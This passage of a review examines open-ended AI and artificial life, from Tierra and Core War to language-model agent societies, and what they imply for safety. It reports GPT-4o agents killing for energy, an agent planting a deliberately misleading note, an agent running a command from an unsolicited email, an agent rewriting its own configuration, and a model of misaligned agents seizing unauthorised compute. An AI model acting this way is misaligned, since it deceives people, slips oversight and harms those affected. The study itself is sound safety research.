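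A simpler judge was indeed misled by superficial novelty. It represented each task description as a list of numbers, grouped similar descriptions, and treated a task outside the existing groups as new. It worked as well as GPT-3 on numerical repeats, but did significantly worse when the researchers added combinations of tasks the agent could already learn separately. Such a judge can rate "collect wood and stone" as newer than "collect coal" because the description is longer, although only coal requires a new skill.

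ASAL also measures novelty by distance, and Kumar and colleagues seem to have been aware of the danger. They left their most flexible kind of world out of the search for lasting novelty because they suspected it would produce no meaningful structure. In the extreme case, a world that could set every pixel directly could score very well by showing an unrelated photograph at each step, with nothing resembling life in it.

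The model can also approve a proposal because its description promises more than the task contains. The agent experiences only the code. In one task that Faldor and colleagues publish in full, the description asks a robot to pick up 15 pieces of debris at a construction site, put each in the correct bin, avoid moving vehicles and return to its starting point. In the code, a piece counts as picked up when the robot touches it, and as placed when the piece then touches the right bin. The bins are solid blocks, and a robot could complete the cleanup by nudging the debris against them.

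No agent exploited this task, because it comes from the long run without training, and nothing suggests that the model wrote the description to win approval. But a generator rewarded for approval would benefit from pairing impressive descriptions with easy code. To catch this, the judge would have to check what the code requires, which is harder than checking whether the idea sounds new.

The construction site also has an ordinary scored objective, the reward written by the model, which an agent could game as Sims's creatures gamed theirs. Faldor and colleagues argue that the separate check for success is less vulnerable because agents do not train on it. That protects the training, but the check still determines which tasks enter the archive as solved, so its errors can influence later proposals. When 50 people assessed the agents' performance, their answers matched the check 72.7 per cent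 of the time. Judging whether a robot has finished a task is usually easier than judging whether the task was interesting.

The remaining danger is that a generator and a judge that use the same model share its blind spots, so the model may propose a dull idea and approve it because of the same error. If 10 per cent of proposals are mistakes of this kind, a judge that misses a fifth of them lets through 2 per cent of all proposals, while a judge with the same mistaken belief lets through the full 10 per cent. OMNI's kitchen experiment had no separate judge, since GPT-4 proposed the tasks and decided that they were interesting in the same answer.

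Using a different company's model as the judge may help less than one would hope. Gangloff found that judges built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama agreed closely, and Kumar and colleagues concluded that the choice of foundation model seemed to matter little. Models can agree because they are both right, but close agreement makes a second model less of an independent check.

Superficial novelty is the only one of these routes supported by experiments in open-ended search. The evidence comes from the older formulas and from the judge that grouped descriptions, though that judge faced a fixed list of tasks and nothing was learning to exploit it. The papers on OMNI, OMNI-EPIC and ASAL report no proposal that succeeded through flattering words or a shared blind spot, so those two routes are inferences from how the systems work. OMNI-EPIC's judge rejected only 1 of 23 tasks in the run with training,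 which could mean that the generator proposed good tasks or that the judge favored the same kinds of tasks as the generator.

### How well models know what people value

The more a judge's preferences differ from people's, the more there is to exploit. Gangloff measured this difference in mathematics, where people leave a record of what they value. In Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked proofs, contributors mark the main results of each file, curators keep lists of important theorems, and some theorems have names. Gangloff asked a 2024 Qwen model to rate how significant working mathematicians would consider each theorem, with its name hidden, and compared the model with a formula fitted to computable features, such as statement length and the depth of the chain of results behind the theorem.

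The table gives the probability that a theorem people had singled out ranked above a theorem from the same field that they had not singled out. Random ranking would give 0.5.

| How people singled the theorem out | Length of proof relative to statement | Language model | All computed features | Model and features together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as a main result | 0.685 | 0.759 | 0.783 | 0.813 |
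| Included in a curated list | 0.666 | 0.814 | 0.833 | 0.871 |
| Given a name | 0.693 | 0.767 | 0.830 | 0.844 |

This comparison gave the model only the statement of each theorem. With the proof as well, the model matched the features on main results and named theorems and beat them on curated lists. So a language model is a much better judge than the single formula, which supports the basic idea behind OMNI. The model also did slightly better on papers posted after its release than on older ones, so it was not just reproducing what it had learned about famous papers.

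Gangloff traces the model's advantage on curated lists to its knowledge of results that people already teach and survey. That knowledge helps less in a search for things nobody has seen. The model scored only 0.591 at predicting which results later papers would cite. On new definitions it scored 0.549, barely better than guessing. Later use of a definition was a better guide, at 0.677, but that information does not exist when someone proposes the definition.

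Another of Gangloff's tests resembles the twenty renamed tasks more closely. A language model took 1,467 results that people had singled out and wrote dull variants of each, such as special cases, weaker versions and routine generalisations. Nobody had designed the variants to fool the judge, but with trivial ones removed, it ranked the original first in only 45 per cent of groups, compared with 26 per cent for a random choice. Newer models may do better. The record of human choices is also imperfect, since people sometimes highlight a result because it is useful for teaching.

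A judge that is accurate on average can also mislead a search that keeps only the highest-scoring proposals, because those scores tend to be too high. Suppose each score is the proposal's true value plus an independent error, both normally distributed with the same spread. Half of a proposal's lead over the average score is then, on average, error. Measured in standard deviations of true value, the top score among 1,000 proposals will be about 4.6 above average, but that proposal's true value will be only about 2.3 above. The best proposal in the pool would be about 3.2 above. This happens even when nothing adapts to the judge, and a generator that learned which of the judge's errors raise scores could widen the gap further.

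### A judge that remembers

A judge that is given the history of a search is harder to exploit, because what it rewards changes as the search proceeds. If one of the twenty renamed tasks gets through, the judge can compare the next with it, and the same apparent novelty should not count twice. ASAL's score works this way, ranking a world lower when a picture resembles any earlier one. In OMNI, a task that is interesting for a beginner becomes boring once the agent has mastered something similar. Sims's formula for speed, by contrast, rewarded falling over in every generation until he changed it. Faldor and colleagues found that removing the archive made OMNI-EPIC's tasks less varied, which suggests that the memory is useful.

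The memory is incomplete, though, because the language models in OMNI-EPIC could not read the whole archive at once. The system gave the judge only the tasks whose descriptions and code seemed most similar to the new one. It measured similarity by comparing lists of numbers, much like the simple judge that overrated combined tasks in Crafter. If a dull repeat scored as different enough, the system might not give the judge the original to compare it with. Models that can read more of the archive would reduce this problem.

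A history of earlier tasks also changes what the judge counts as new, but not what it counts as worthwhile. A judge that overrates grand descriptions will overrate the next one too, as long as it concerns something different. Since the supply of trivial tasks is unlimited, a generator could keep passing as novel by proposing a different trivial task each time.

Zhang and colleagues propose correcting the judge's sense of what is worthwhile by updating it with new human ratings, much as AI companies train chat models on people's preferences. They had not tested this, and it would require people to keep reviewing the system's output. Gangloff's results suggest also combining the model with computed features, which would take less human effort. Each catches some things the other misses, and a generator would have to satisfy both. But features have weaknesses too, because theorems with long proofs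 and short statements tend to score well, and Gangloff notes that a routine computation can have that form.

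## What has happened in open-ended worlds run with language models?

In OMNI and OMNI-EPIC, language models choose or write the tasks that another agent practises. Other worlds give language models roles closer to those of Tierra's programs. In some, a model writes the programs that compete. In others, the models are the inhabitants, and they gather energy, spend money or produce offspring. Only some of these worlds have a score, and in several, programs or agents did well in ways nobody had asked for.

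### Core War with a language model as the programmer

Core War, the 1984 game from which digital worlds descend, is played in a ring of memory, usually 8,000 cells that each hold one instruction. A program, called a warrior, starts with one process, and the virtual machine runs one instruction for each warrior in turn. A process dies if it executes DAT, an instruction that only marks data. Warriors attack by writing DATs where an enemy's process may execute them, and the last warrior running wins. Some scatter DATs through memory, some copy themselves to many places, and some search for the enemy before attacking.

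In *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the warriors. The system starts with one warrior, and the model writes and repeatedly edits new ones to beat it. The best of these becomes a second opponent, and in each later round the model must produce a warrior that does well against all the earlier winners at once. The title refers to the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species must keep adapting just to keep their place, because their rivals adapt too.

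The experimenters' code scores every battle. If N warriors fight for T steps, each warrior earns

sum over all steps of (N/T) × A / (number of warriors alive)

where A is 1 while the warrior is alive and 0 afterwards. In a battle between two, each earns 1 if both survive to the end. A warrior that kills its opponent halfway through earns 1.5 and leaves the opponent with 0.5. The result depends on the opponents, but the formula never changes, so no warrior can alter what counts as winning.

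The first experiment stopped after one round. For each of 294 warriors written by people, the researchers ran a separate 1,000-step search for a program that would beat it. Together, the resulting programs beat or drew with 283 of the warriors, but a typical program beat or drew with only 28 per cent of them. Each search scored programs against a single opponent, so it produced a specialist in that opponent.

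The researchers ran the full procedure 96 times, each time from a different human-written warrior, and tested the winners against 317 warriors written by people. The winners became more robust from round to round, beating or drawing with a growing share of these warriors, and one evolved warrior beat 80 per cent of them. Loops in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A were 77 per cent rarer when each new warrior faced up to ten earlier winners than when it faced only the last one.

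Winners from different runs also became more alike in how they fared against the 317 opponents, although their code stayed just as varied. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects. The trend is weak, since it appears only when they pool many runs, and their fitted curve implies that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. It is still evidence against the hope that an arms race will keep producing variety, because this one pushed separate runs towards one all-round way of fighting.

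The researchers measured how warriors fought and did not study parasitism. Their design gives it little opportunity to arise. A warrior may copy itself many times during a battle, but those copies disappear when the battle ends, and the system decides whether to keep the warrior by its score alone. Earlier winners also stay unchanged, so a victim could not evolve a defence.

### Language models that reproduce

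Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, built organisms that do more of the copying themselves. Each is a very small language model that has memorized one text. The text is both its genome and a program for training a language model. Surrounding software, which Hintze calls the box, prompts the model, records the text it writes, and runs that text, which trains a new model to write the same text. If the parent makes a mistake in writing, the offspring inherits it as a mutation. Like Ray's ancestor, this one had to be designed, but a language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, designed it.

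In three successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of the ancestor's 20 offspring were exact copies. Every error in the others was fatal, a problem that Ray had avoided by inventing his own language. Hintze instead moved the settings for the network and its training into 48 lines that a mutation could damage without stopping the program. The settings were deliberately poor, so that only about 5.5 per cent of offspring were exact copies.

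A hundred of these organisms then competed. Each had a budget of 40 trillion arithmetic operations per generation, and each offspring used 1 trillion. An organism whose training used C trillion could have 40 − C offspring, rounded down. The ancestor's training took 15.6 trillion, which left enough for 24 offspring. Only one or two of those were exact copies. The box drew the next hundred organisms at random from all the offspring, without testing them first.

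After 16 generations, 92 per cent of offspring were exact copies. Two mutations account for most of the change. Each merged two lines of settings so that neither line worked. By luck, the first mutation widened the network and the second made it learn faster. No score rewarded accuracy, but inaccurate copiers wasted their budgets on offspring that could not reproduce.

An earlier version of the experiment did have a score, and a mutant exploited it. Hintze chose parents with a probability proportional to 1/C, where C measured the resources used in training, so organisms that used less became parents more often. In generation 17, a mutant with broken settings that hardly trained its model took 99 of the 100 places. Its offspring could not replicate, and the population died out in the next generation. Under the fixed budget, such a mutant could have had at most about 40 offspring, all sterile,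 and its line would have ended with them.

In another design, organisms found a way to exploit the rules. They passed on their weights, the numbers inside the network, by writing a program that copied them with small random changes. The box also scored them on a game of catching falling blocks. Most random changes that affected the program damaged it, and at the highest of four mutation rates most of the 100 populations died out. Twelve populations stopped mutating instead. Nearly all of their organisms wrote the symbol # into the line that applied the random changes. Python ignores whatever follows that symbol on a line, so the mutation rate was still set but no longer used.

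As in the earlier experiments where mutation rates could evolve, selection favoured turning mutation off, and these populations could no longer improve at the game. Hintze then gave a fitness of zero to any child identical to its parent. All 80 populations under that rule died out, some because of harmful mutations and others because too few children differed from their parents. Most mutations were still harmful, so the rule did not remove the selection pressure against mutation.

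Hintze reports no parasites in these experiments. Each organism works in its own folder and cannot read the others' folders. This precaution protects the computer and forces organisms to reproduce through their genomes, but it also removes the access that Tierra's parasites depended on.

All these organisms are tiny, with about ten thousand to 1.2 million parameters. Hintze also had a pre-trained model with 600 million parameters teach a newly built one from its own output. After 2 billion tokens (pieces of words), the child could write the genome almost perfectly, but its advantage over guessing on standard tests was only about a third of its parent's. Larger models therefore still reproduce poorly by this method.

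### A population that grows only when it is large

A population can also grow by adding members that are not copies of existing ones. Crawley and Tanaka (2026) model this case mathematically in *Ecology of AI Agents*, without an experiment. They consider a group of misaligned agents that gains unauthorised computing resources and uses them to run more agents, and examine when such a group would grow or die out.

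Let N be the number of agents, and let p(N) be the probability that a joint attempt to add members succeeds. A success adds κ new agents for each existing one, and a fraction μ of the agents disappears over the same period τ. Then

τ dN/dt = N (κ p(N) − μ)

The population grows when p(N) is greater than μ/κ. If agents work alone, their chance of success does not depend on N, so a large group is no more likely to grow than a small one. If they pool their work, the model assumes that

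p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β)

where p₀ is the success rate of a tested group of size N₀, and β measures how much extra agents help.

In the paper's example, 16 agents succeed 10 per cent of the time but need a 20 per cent success rate to replace their losses. With β = 0.035, they reach that rate at N = 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 463 agents. Groups of the same agents shrink below that size and grow above it, which ecologists call a strong Allee effect. The model in which replicators copy one another also had such a threshold.

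The threshold is very sensitive to β. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β to published results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents on a software security benchmark and got values from 0.025 to 0.069. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, the threshold would be about 1,800 agents at 0.025 and about 90 at 0.069. They treat the fits only as a consistency check. Each fit uses only three points, and the benchmark does not measure whether agents can add members. Crowding could also limit growth. In a variant where coordination becomes harder in large groups, a population grows only if it has between 761 and 2,610 agents. The model does not show that any existing population is near such a threshold.

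An agent in this model that left the work to others would still gain from a joint success, but such parasites cannot spread because the model holds the mix of agents fixed. In the shared-copier model, where parasites could spread, they destroyed the whole population. The theory does not cover whether free-riders would have a similar effect on collaborating agents.

### Agents that can rob one another

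Simulated societies of language-model agents give better evidence of exploitation. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested eight models in a world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation of agents competing for resources. On a 30-by-30 grid, an agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, and it dies when it runs out. The prompt described the world and the possible actions, which included sharing energy and killing another agent to take its energy. It included no instruction to survive, and the agents were not scored.

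In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no source of more. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked in half of theirs. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials. When the prompt presented the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 per cent. The percentages and their spreads are consistent with six trials per model, so small differences between models mean little, but GPT-4o's attacks and the effect of the change in wording are hard to dismiss.

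Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on human text gives models habits that favour survival. Unlike Tierra's parasites, the attacks in these two-agent trials could not have come from selection inside the world, because the trials were too short for agents to have descendants and did not change the models. Killing for energy was not a rule exploit, because the designers had included it in the list of actions and the experiment measured whether agents would choose it.

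*TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a larger society that begins with twenty agents, all run by the same language model. They start on a 50 by 50 grid with enough energy for a short time and live for at most 100 steps. They can collect food, give energy to a neighbour or steal it, reproduce, and write notes that remain after they die. Offspring inherit a list of personality traits with random changes. Nothing scores the agents while the world runs. Afterwards, Claude models read the records, label the agents' behaviour and rate how novel the notes were. Agents never receive these ratings, which removes the most direct way to game them.

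In one run, two agents repeatedly stole energy from each other in the first few steps, until one moved away. In another episode, an agent left a note warning that food was scarce in the south. According to its recorded reasoning, it hoped to mislead the others and have a clear path for itself. An agent that steps onto a note receives the text in its next prompt, so a false note can influence whoever finds it. Tierra's parasites ran a similar risk when they called a hyperparasite's code.

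Aggressive acts were rare, and agents often shared energy. The paper links this to the training that makes chat models cooperative. The designers had tried to offset that tendency by adding traits for dominance and honesty to the agents' personalities, so some of the hostility may come from the set-up. Labelled aggression was highest when agents could not read one another's notes, averaging only about one act for every eight agents.

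The prompt had a larger effect than the chance to steal. Under minimal guidance, populations lasted an average of 1,671 steps, and each agent wrote about five notes. When the prompt urged agents to be creative, they wrote almost ten notes each, but the populations lasted only 108 steps because the agents neglected food and reproduction to write. Although no code scored creativity, the instruction worked much like an objective.

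In *Evolutionary ecology of words* (2025), populations of words compete and a language model supplies new ones. The name of the deadliest malaria parasite, *Plasmodium falciparum*, came to fill up to 60 per cent of one population. The word did not behave like a parasite, because it did not rely on a host to be copied.

In most of these societies, unlike in Tierra, agents can reason at length without depleting their resources. *The Energy Society* (2026) links an agent's survival to the number of tokens it generates, so long deliberation uses up the resource the agent needs to stay active.

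### Six agents on the open internet

*Conversable Complexity* (2026) distinguishes simulated worlds such as TerraLingua from "Artificial Life in the wild", where agents act in real online settings. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes an example of the second kind, in which six agents ran for about twelve weeks, up to mid-June 2026, on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The agents had long-term memory, software tools, internet access and a way to receive payments. Each model call used up part of an agent's budget, and an agent with none left would stop running. The researchers gave the agents no tasks.

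OpenLife has no numerical reward. A language model reviews an agent's actions and their results, then comments in words. If the same lesson recurs, the system proposes a change to a file that guides the agent's behaviour, and the agent can adopt or ignore it. Masumori and colleagues argue that reducing the comments to a number would bring back the fixed objective they wanted to avoid. They have not yet measured how well the method works. Errors in the comments matter, as an interestingness judge's errors do, because the comments can affect an agent's behaviour. However, a favourable comment does not cause the agent to be copied or to live longer.

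The agents developed different social positions in their shared chat. Sami received the most messages from the others, liv contacted the others most, and a third agent stayed on the edge of the group. The writing they did on their own initiative also became easier to tell apart, although they still sounded alike in conversation. On about the 79th day, sami published a short book of its essays. Six days later a stranger bought it for 5 dollars, the first income an agent had earned outside any assigned task.

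That sum would have covered a third of one day's allowance. The agents started with a fixed balance of 600 dollars and did not earn enough to keep going, so from 9 May the researchers paid an allowance of 15 dollars a day. Masumori and colleagues blame the agents' limited ability to organise their own work and an internet that offers them few ways to earn money.

The exploitation Masumori and colleagues describe came from outside. An agent named liv was offered an access key in an unsolicited email and ran a command with the key before checking who had sent it. Another agent identified a fraudulent marketplace for odd jobs and warned the rest. The agents then began to record how much they trusted each contact and built a system for vouching for one another. The researchers had not seen the agents capture resources or try to escape their limits. They add that this does not guarantee safety,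 because people monitored the agents and could stop any of them.

In late April, while the system was running, the researchers removed a default instruction that told the agents to have no independent goals and not to seek power or their own preservation. They also began describing the agents as artificial life. Self-initiated messages then rose steeply, but the researchers cannot tell how much of the rise was spontaneous and how much came from the new wording. People also created accounts and repaired faults for the agents, and the agents could read about the project online. OpenLife is therefore good evidence that such a system can run for weeks with support, but weak evidence about what agents would do if left alone.

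### How far each world is from Tierra

The deletion test that showed Tierra does not depend on its count of offspring also shows which newer worlds depend on a score.

| World | What decides which programs or agents last | What a successful one passes on | Exploitation reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core War with a language model | A score for survival in battle | Its code, which the model may edit | Specialists that beat few other opponents |
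| Self-replicating models with a fixed budget | Computing cost and accurate copying | Its genome, with errors | None |
| Sugarscape-style world | Energy | The same unchanged model | Killing for energy |
| TerraLingua | Energy and a fixed lifespan | Personality traits, and notes that others can use | Theft and a deliberate deception |
| OpenLife | A budget, which the researchers topped up | No offspring, but the agent keeps its memory | Scams by outsiders |

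The Core War system is furthest from Tierra because it could not choose a winner without its score. TerraLingua would run unchanged without the models that rate its notes. OpenLife's agents would behave differently without the comments on their actions, but the budget would still determine how long they lasted. Hintze's box has to count operations because they limit the number of offspring. That count works more like Tierra's division of processor time than like a score, because an organism gains nothing from offspring that take few operations to make but cannot reproduce. The fixed-budget population is therefore closest to Tierra.

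A society of agents without a scored objective does not necessarily resemble Tierra. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) argues that language-model agents readily form conventions and communities but are "disinterested", with nothing at stake. It says cooperation and defection require agents that could gain by acting against the group. GPT-4o's attacks seem to count against this, since the attacker gained energy it needed to keep going. But the attack rate fell sharply when the prompt called the situation a game, and the attacker's success did not change the model controlling the next agent.

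A Tierran parasite has no wishes, but when it succeeds, more programs carry its code. This allowed resistance, hyperparasites and cheaters to evolve in turn. Ray's organisms could both pass on their code and run their neighbours'. Hintze's organisms pass on their code but cannot reach one another. Agents in the simulated societies can rob and mislead one another, but the model behind them stays the same. None of the language-model experiments combines inheritance with the ability to exploit neighbours, which may explain why theft and deceit in them have not led to an arms race like Tierra's.

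## What do these worlds suggest about the safety of open-ended AI?

Tierra's organisms could exploit one another without harming anyone outside, because they ran only on a virtual machine. Ray kept them there partly because he feared they would become computer viruses. His 1991 paper also quoted a warning that devices with their own standards of success may not serve human purposes. Both concerns apply to open-ended AI, because its developers want systems that keep inventing things and do useful work in the real world.

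### Keeping evolution inside a machine

Ray later proposed a large region of cyberspace where his organisms would evolve freely and, he hoped, set off a digital version of the Cambrian explosion (Ray, 1995, *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms*). *Provoking a Spontaneous Complexity Increase* (Ray, 1996) described a plan for thousands of people to run a networked Tierra, with organisms moving between their computers.

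Ray (1995) explained in *Containment* why he thought this would be safe. The network would connect only copies of Tierra. When an organism executed an instruction to communicate, the simulation software, which does not evolve, would pass the information to Tierra on another machine. No hardware runs Tierra's language, so an organism would be only data anywhere else. Ray compared Tierra to a mail program. No one controls the people who write messages, and they are sometimes malicious, but their messages do not disrupt the network because they are also just data.

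The argument assumes that the simulation software contains no exploitable errors. Sims's creatures gained free energy from errors in his physics code, and an error in Tierra's communication code could have been more serious. Sun Microsystems hired an outside security expert, Tsutomu Shimomura, to review the project.

Even with error-free software, a mutant could have flooded the network with traffic while obeying all the rules. Ray planned a hard limit on how much each organism could send. If total traffic was still too high, he would charge organisms for network access so that they would evolve to use less. A hard limit works whatever evolves, provided the software enforces it, but a charge works only if organisms cannot find a way to avoid it. Organisms exploit whatever is free, as PolyWorld's cannibals did.

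Ray's comparison with mail is less reassuring for agents that run on language models. A Tierran genome does nothing outside Tierra, but a message can change the behaviour of an agent that reads it. One of the OpenLife agents ran a command from an unsolicited email before checking who had sent it. The mail software had handled the message as data, but the agent treated it as an instruction. Running an agent on a virtual machine therefore does not contain it if it can exchange messages with the outside world.

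### Organisms with their own standards

Ray took his warning from Peter Cariani, who had developed an account of emergence for robotics. Cariani defined emergence as a system no longer behaving as its observer's model predicts. The most demanding kind requires a system to evolve new criteria for selection, and Ray argued that Tierra had done this once its organisms could exploit one another.

Ray was pleased with this result, but he also quoted Cariani's remark that such devices "would not be useful for accomplishing our purposes", since their criteria might diverge from ours. That remark is about usefulness rather than danger, and an organism that serves no human purpose can still be harmless in a sealed world. Ray only needed his organisms to evolve.

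If a developer wants an open-ended system to find new drugs or write software, the system has to favour useful results, and people have to take those results out of it or let it act in the world directly. Contact with the world weakens containment, and the system can game whatever method is used to favour useful results, such as an interestingness judge. Ray avoided both problems by not asking for useful results, but most AI developers don't have that option.

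### What remains without an objective

Removing a scored objective removes one thing that can be gamed. Sims's creatures could not have earned a high score by falling over if nobody had scored them. This is true almost by definition, but few systems are completely free of scores. Even Tierra had a length measure, which 72etq appears to have exploited, and using an interestingness judge brings back a scored objective.

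Selection still happens without an objective as long as some members of a population leave more copies than others and their offspring inherit the differences. The evidence is strong. Replicators took over soups of random programs that had no fitness function, and Hintze's small language models became more accurate copiers even though nothing scored their accuracy. But not every open-ended system meets these conditions. OpenLife's agents, for example, have no offspring.

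Selection favors organisms that succeed under the rules the machine enforces, which may differ from the rules the designer meant. Births that took no energy from the parents in PolyWorld, errors in Sims's physics simulation and a symbol that switched off mutation in Hintze's programs all gave organisms advantages that the designers had not intended. These cases show that selection can find such gaps, but not how often it does, because researchers tend to report surprising cases and seldom count the worlds in which nothing odd happened.

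The absence of an objective therefore does not make a system safe. Such a system would be dangerous only if the behaviour that persists harmed people and the system had some way to reach them. Artificial life offers little evidence on either condition. Its exploits took memory, energy or processor time from other organisms, or misled the experimenters, but they did not affect anyone else.

### Control and creativity

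Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) argue in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* that artificial life researchers have much to contribute to AI safety. They use Tierra as an example of open-ended search and ask whether anyone can control such a search without losing its creativity.

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish what the experimenter wants (the ideal objective) from the pressures that actually drive the search (the explicit incentives). Agents that can learn may also acquire drives of their own. Ray wanted growing diversity, but the only pressure on his organisms was to survive and replicate. In ordinary machine learning, the incentives usually follow directly from the goal, so a developer who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, they are often a guess about which conditions will eventually produce something good. Ecoffet and colleagues compare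 the experimenter to the regulator of an economy, who sets rules for a system of innovation but does not specify its products.

Much work on AI safety aims to give a system an objective that fully reflects human interests, because a powerful optimiser with a slightly wrong objective could do great harm. Ecoffet and colleagues doubt that this aim suits open-ended search, and their main example is biological evolution. Evolution favoured survival and reproduction, which have no obvious connection with justice or art. But humans learned to question their inherited drives, and Ecoffet and colleagues think nearly everything of moral worth came from this break with evolution's incentives. They conclude that it may be good for agents to outgrow the incentives that produced them.

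The example of birth control is less reassuring for a designer, because humans judge it as the organisms that broke from evolution's incentives. If evolution had been a designer who wanted as many descendants as possible, birth control would have been a failure. A developer of open-ended AI would be in that designer's position, and Cariani's warning would apply. Agents that outgrew their incentives might have better values than their makers or much worse ones, and a single case of evolved intelligence cannot show which is more likely.

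Evidence about steering evolution is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia to control a pest failed to do so and caused ecological havoc. The fox breeders chose which animals reproduced, which is similar to applying a fitness function, while the people who released the toads changed an ecosystem and left the rest to natural selection. Ray was in a similar position to the people who released the toads, except that he could restart his world.

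Ecoffet and colleagues make few confident recommendations and mostly propose experiments. One is to run an open-ended search for a while, split it into copies with different random seeds, and measure how far they diverge. Taylor's repeated runs of Cosmos were an early test of this kind, and they suggest that a designer could not rely on one run to predict the next. Another is a benchmark in which a search must find as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. It would test whether a search can avoid harm while exploring, before anyone has checked what it will find.

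### Is unpredictability part of the definition?

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that an AI must be open-ended to surpass humans across a wide range of tasks. They reason that such a system would have to make new discoveries, and that training on a fixed collection of human data is unlikely to teach it how. They expect progress from combining foundation models, which have learned what people find interesting, with algorithms that keep searching.

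They define open-endedness from the point of view of an observer who watches a system produce one artifact after another and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting artifact T after seeing the artifacts up to time t. The system is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with

ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T)

It is learnable if watching for longer always helps, so that for all t < t′ < T,

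ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T)

An open-ended system satisfies both conditions. A television showing random static does not, because once the observer has learned that the picture is random, later images are no harder to predict. A television that keeps switching to unrelated kinds of noise also fails, because past channels do not help the observer predict the next one.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, adopt this definition and argue that safety work must come before open-ended AI agents are deployed. They consider such systems intrinsically unpredictable because, if some later artifact is always harder to predict, an observer at any given time cannot foresee whether everything that follows will be safe. They add that ordinary reinforcement learning has a fixed reward, which gives some indication of what an agent will do.

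The conclusion holds for an observer who checks a system once, but the definition does not settle whether it holds for one who keeps watching. Suppose the system produces one artifact a day, and someone who has watched until day t predicts the artifact of day T with an error of T − t. Both conditions hold, and someone who stops watching on day 10 has an error of 90 for day 100, while someone who watches until day 99 has an error of only 1. If the error is instead T² − t², both conditions still hold, but an observer who never stops watching has an error of 21 for day 11 and 199 for day 100, so the error grows even under constant observation. The definition therefore implies that a single safety check goes out of date, but not that continuous monitoring must fail. An early inspection of Ofria's test in Avida would have gone out of date in this way, because the organisms that evaded the test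 spread only later.

Unpredictable artifacts are not necessarily harmful. Sheth and colleagues measure harm with a separate function, and they acknowledge that novelty and learnability alone do not imply a loss of alignment with human values. How many unpredictable artifacts would be dangerous is an empirical question. It presumably depends on what the system can do, since a novel chess opening, for example, is unlikely to hurt anyone.

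Hughes and colleagues also discuss the risk that people will no longer understand what a system produces. By their definition, such a system would stop being open-ended for human observers, because they could no longer learn from it. This supports their view that safety and usefulness go together, but the definition would not make the system safe. The system could keep producing things and acting on them after it stopped meeting the definition, so designers would have to build in explanations that let people follow it.

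### The proposed trade-off and its critics

Sheth and colleagues also claim that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. They support this mainly with examples, not a proof. The trade-off may not always be strict, because Taylor's ban on taking neighbours' energy in Cosmos left more room for evolution, although it also ruled out any contest between attackers and defenders.

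The recent incidents they cite involve agents that are not fully open-ended but that they say show early signs of the same dynamics. In one, an agent running on the software OpenClaw deleted emails from a user's inbox after losing an instruction to ask for confirmation first. It lost the instruction because its working memory was full, not because it was searching for novelty, so the incident is weak evidence for their claim about unpredictability. In a more relevant incident, an OpenClaw agent reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. The agent had changed one of the rules that guided it, which Tierra's organisms could not do.

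Sheth and colleagues caution that cooperation among agents in controlled settings may not last in longer and less constrained ones. This is their reply to researchers who expect groups of agents to develop cooperation without outside control. Tierra supports their caution, since cheaters evolved there to exploit social organisms. Sheth and colleagues agree with researchers who value open-ended search as a way to find weaknesses in AI models and make them more robust, but point out that the same ability to adapt can also produce failures that are harder to predict.

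The most sceptical objection is that constraints on open-ended systems may not work, or may destroy what makes the systems valuable. Sheth and colleagues reply that they want early analysis of the risks, not broad limits on development. This answers the charge that they are too cautious, but does not address the doubt about whether constraints would work.

One proposed remedy is an overseer that evolves alongside the system it supervises, so that its checks keep up with new behaviour. However, replicators in Stringmol lost some of their checks once parasites became rare, and an overseer selected for efficiency might likewise drop checks during a long period without incidents. Designers could prevent this by fixing some checks in place, but those checks would no longer adapt.

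### How far the comparison with Tierra goes

Tierra's organisms had no representation of Ray or of what he wanted, and Ofria's organisms evaded his test without any such knowledge. Evasion therefore does not require understanding. An AI agent that can read about its developers and reason about tests would probably find the same gaps sooner.

AI agents can also find exploits that mutation would almost never reach. Suppose an exploit needs one particular mutation that occurs once in a million copies. After a million copies, there is a 63 per cent chance that it has appeared at least once. If the exploit needs two such mutations in the same copy, the chance falls to about one in a million. The need for simultaneous mutations probably helps explain why Cosmos had no parasites. It gives much less protection against a language model, which can write a whole new program in one attempt, as GPT-4.1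 mini did in Core War.

Tierra was also small, with a few hundred organisms in its usual soup. A larger world would produce more variants, but it may also have room for types that keep one another in check, as Stringmol's grid did. The evidence from small worlds therefore does not show whether exploitation gets worse as worlds grow.

Ray had far more control than the developer of a deployed agent would have. He could stop a run, change a rule and start again from one ancestor, and nothing in the old soup affected the new one. His software saved successful genotypes with the name of each one's immediate ancestor, so he could trace a parasite's descent. Sheth and colleagues expect this to be much harder for open-ended AI, because small changes cascade and nobody can easily recreate the environment the system responded to. Correcting a rule after an agent has exploited it also doesn't undo what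 the agent has already done, such as sending emails.

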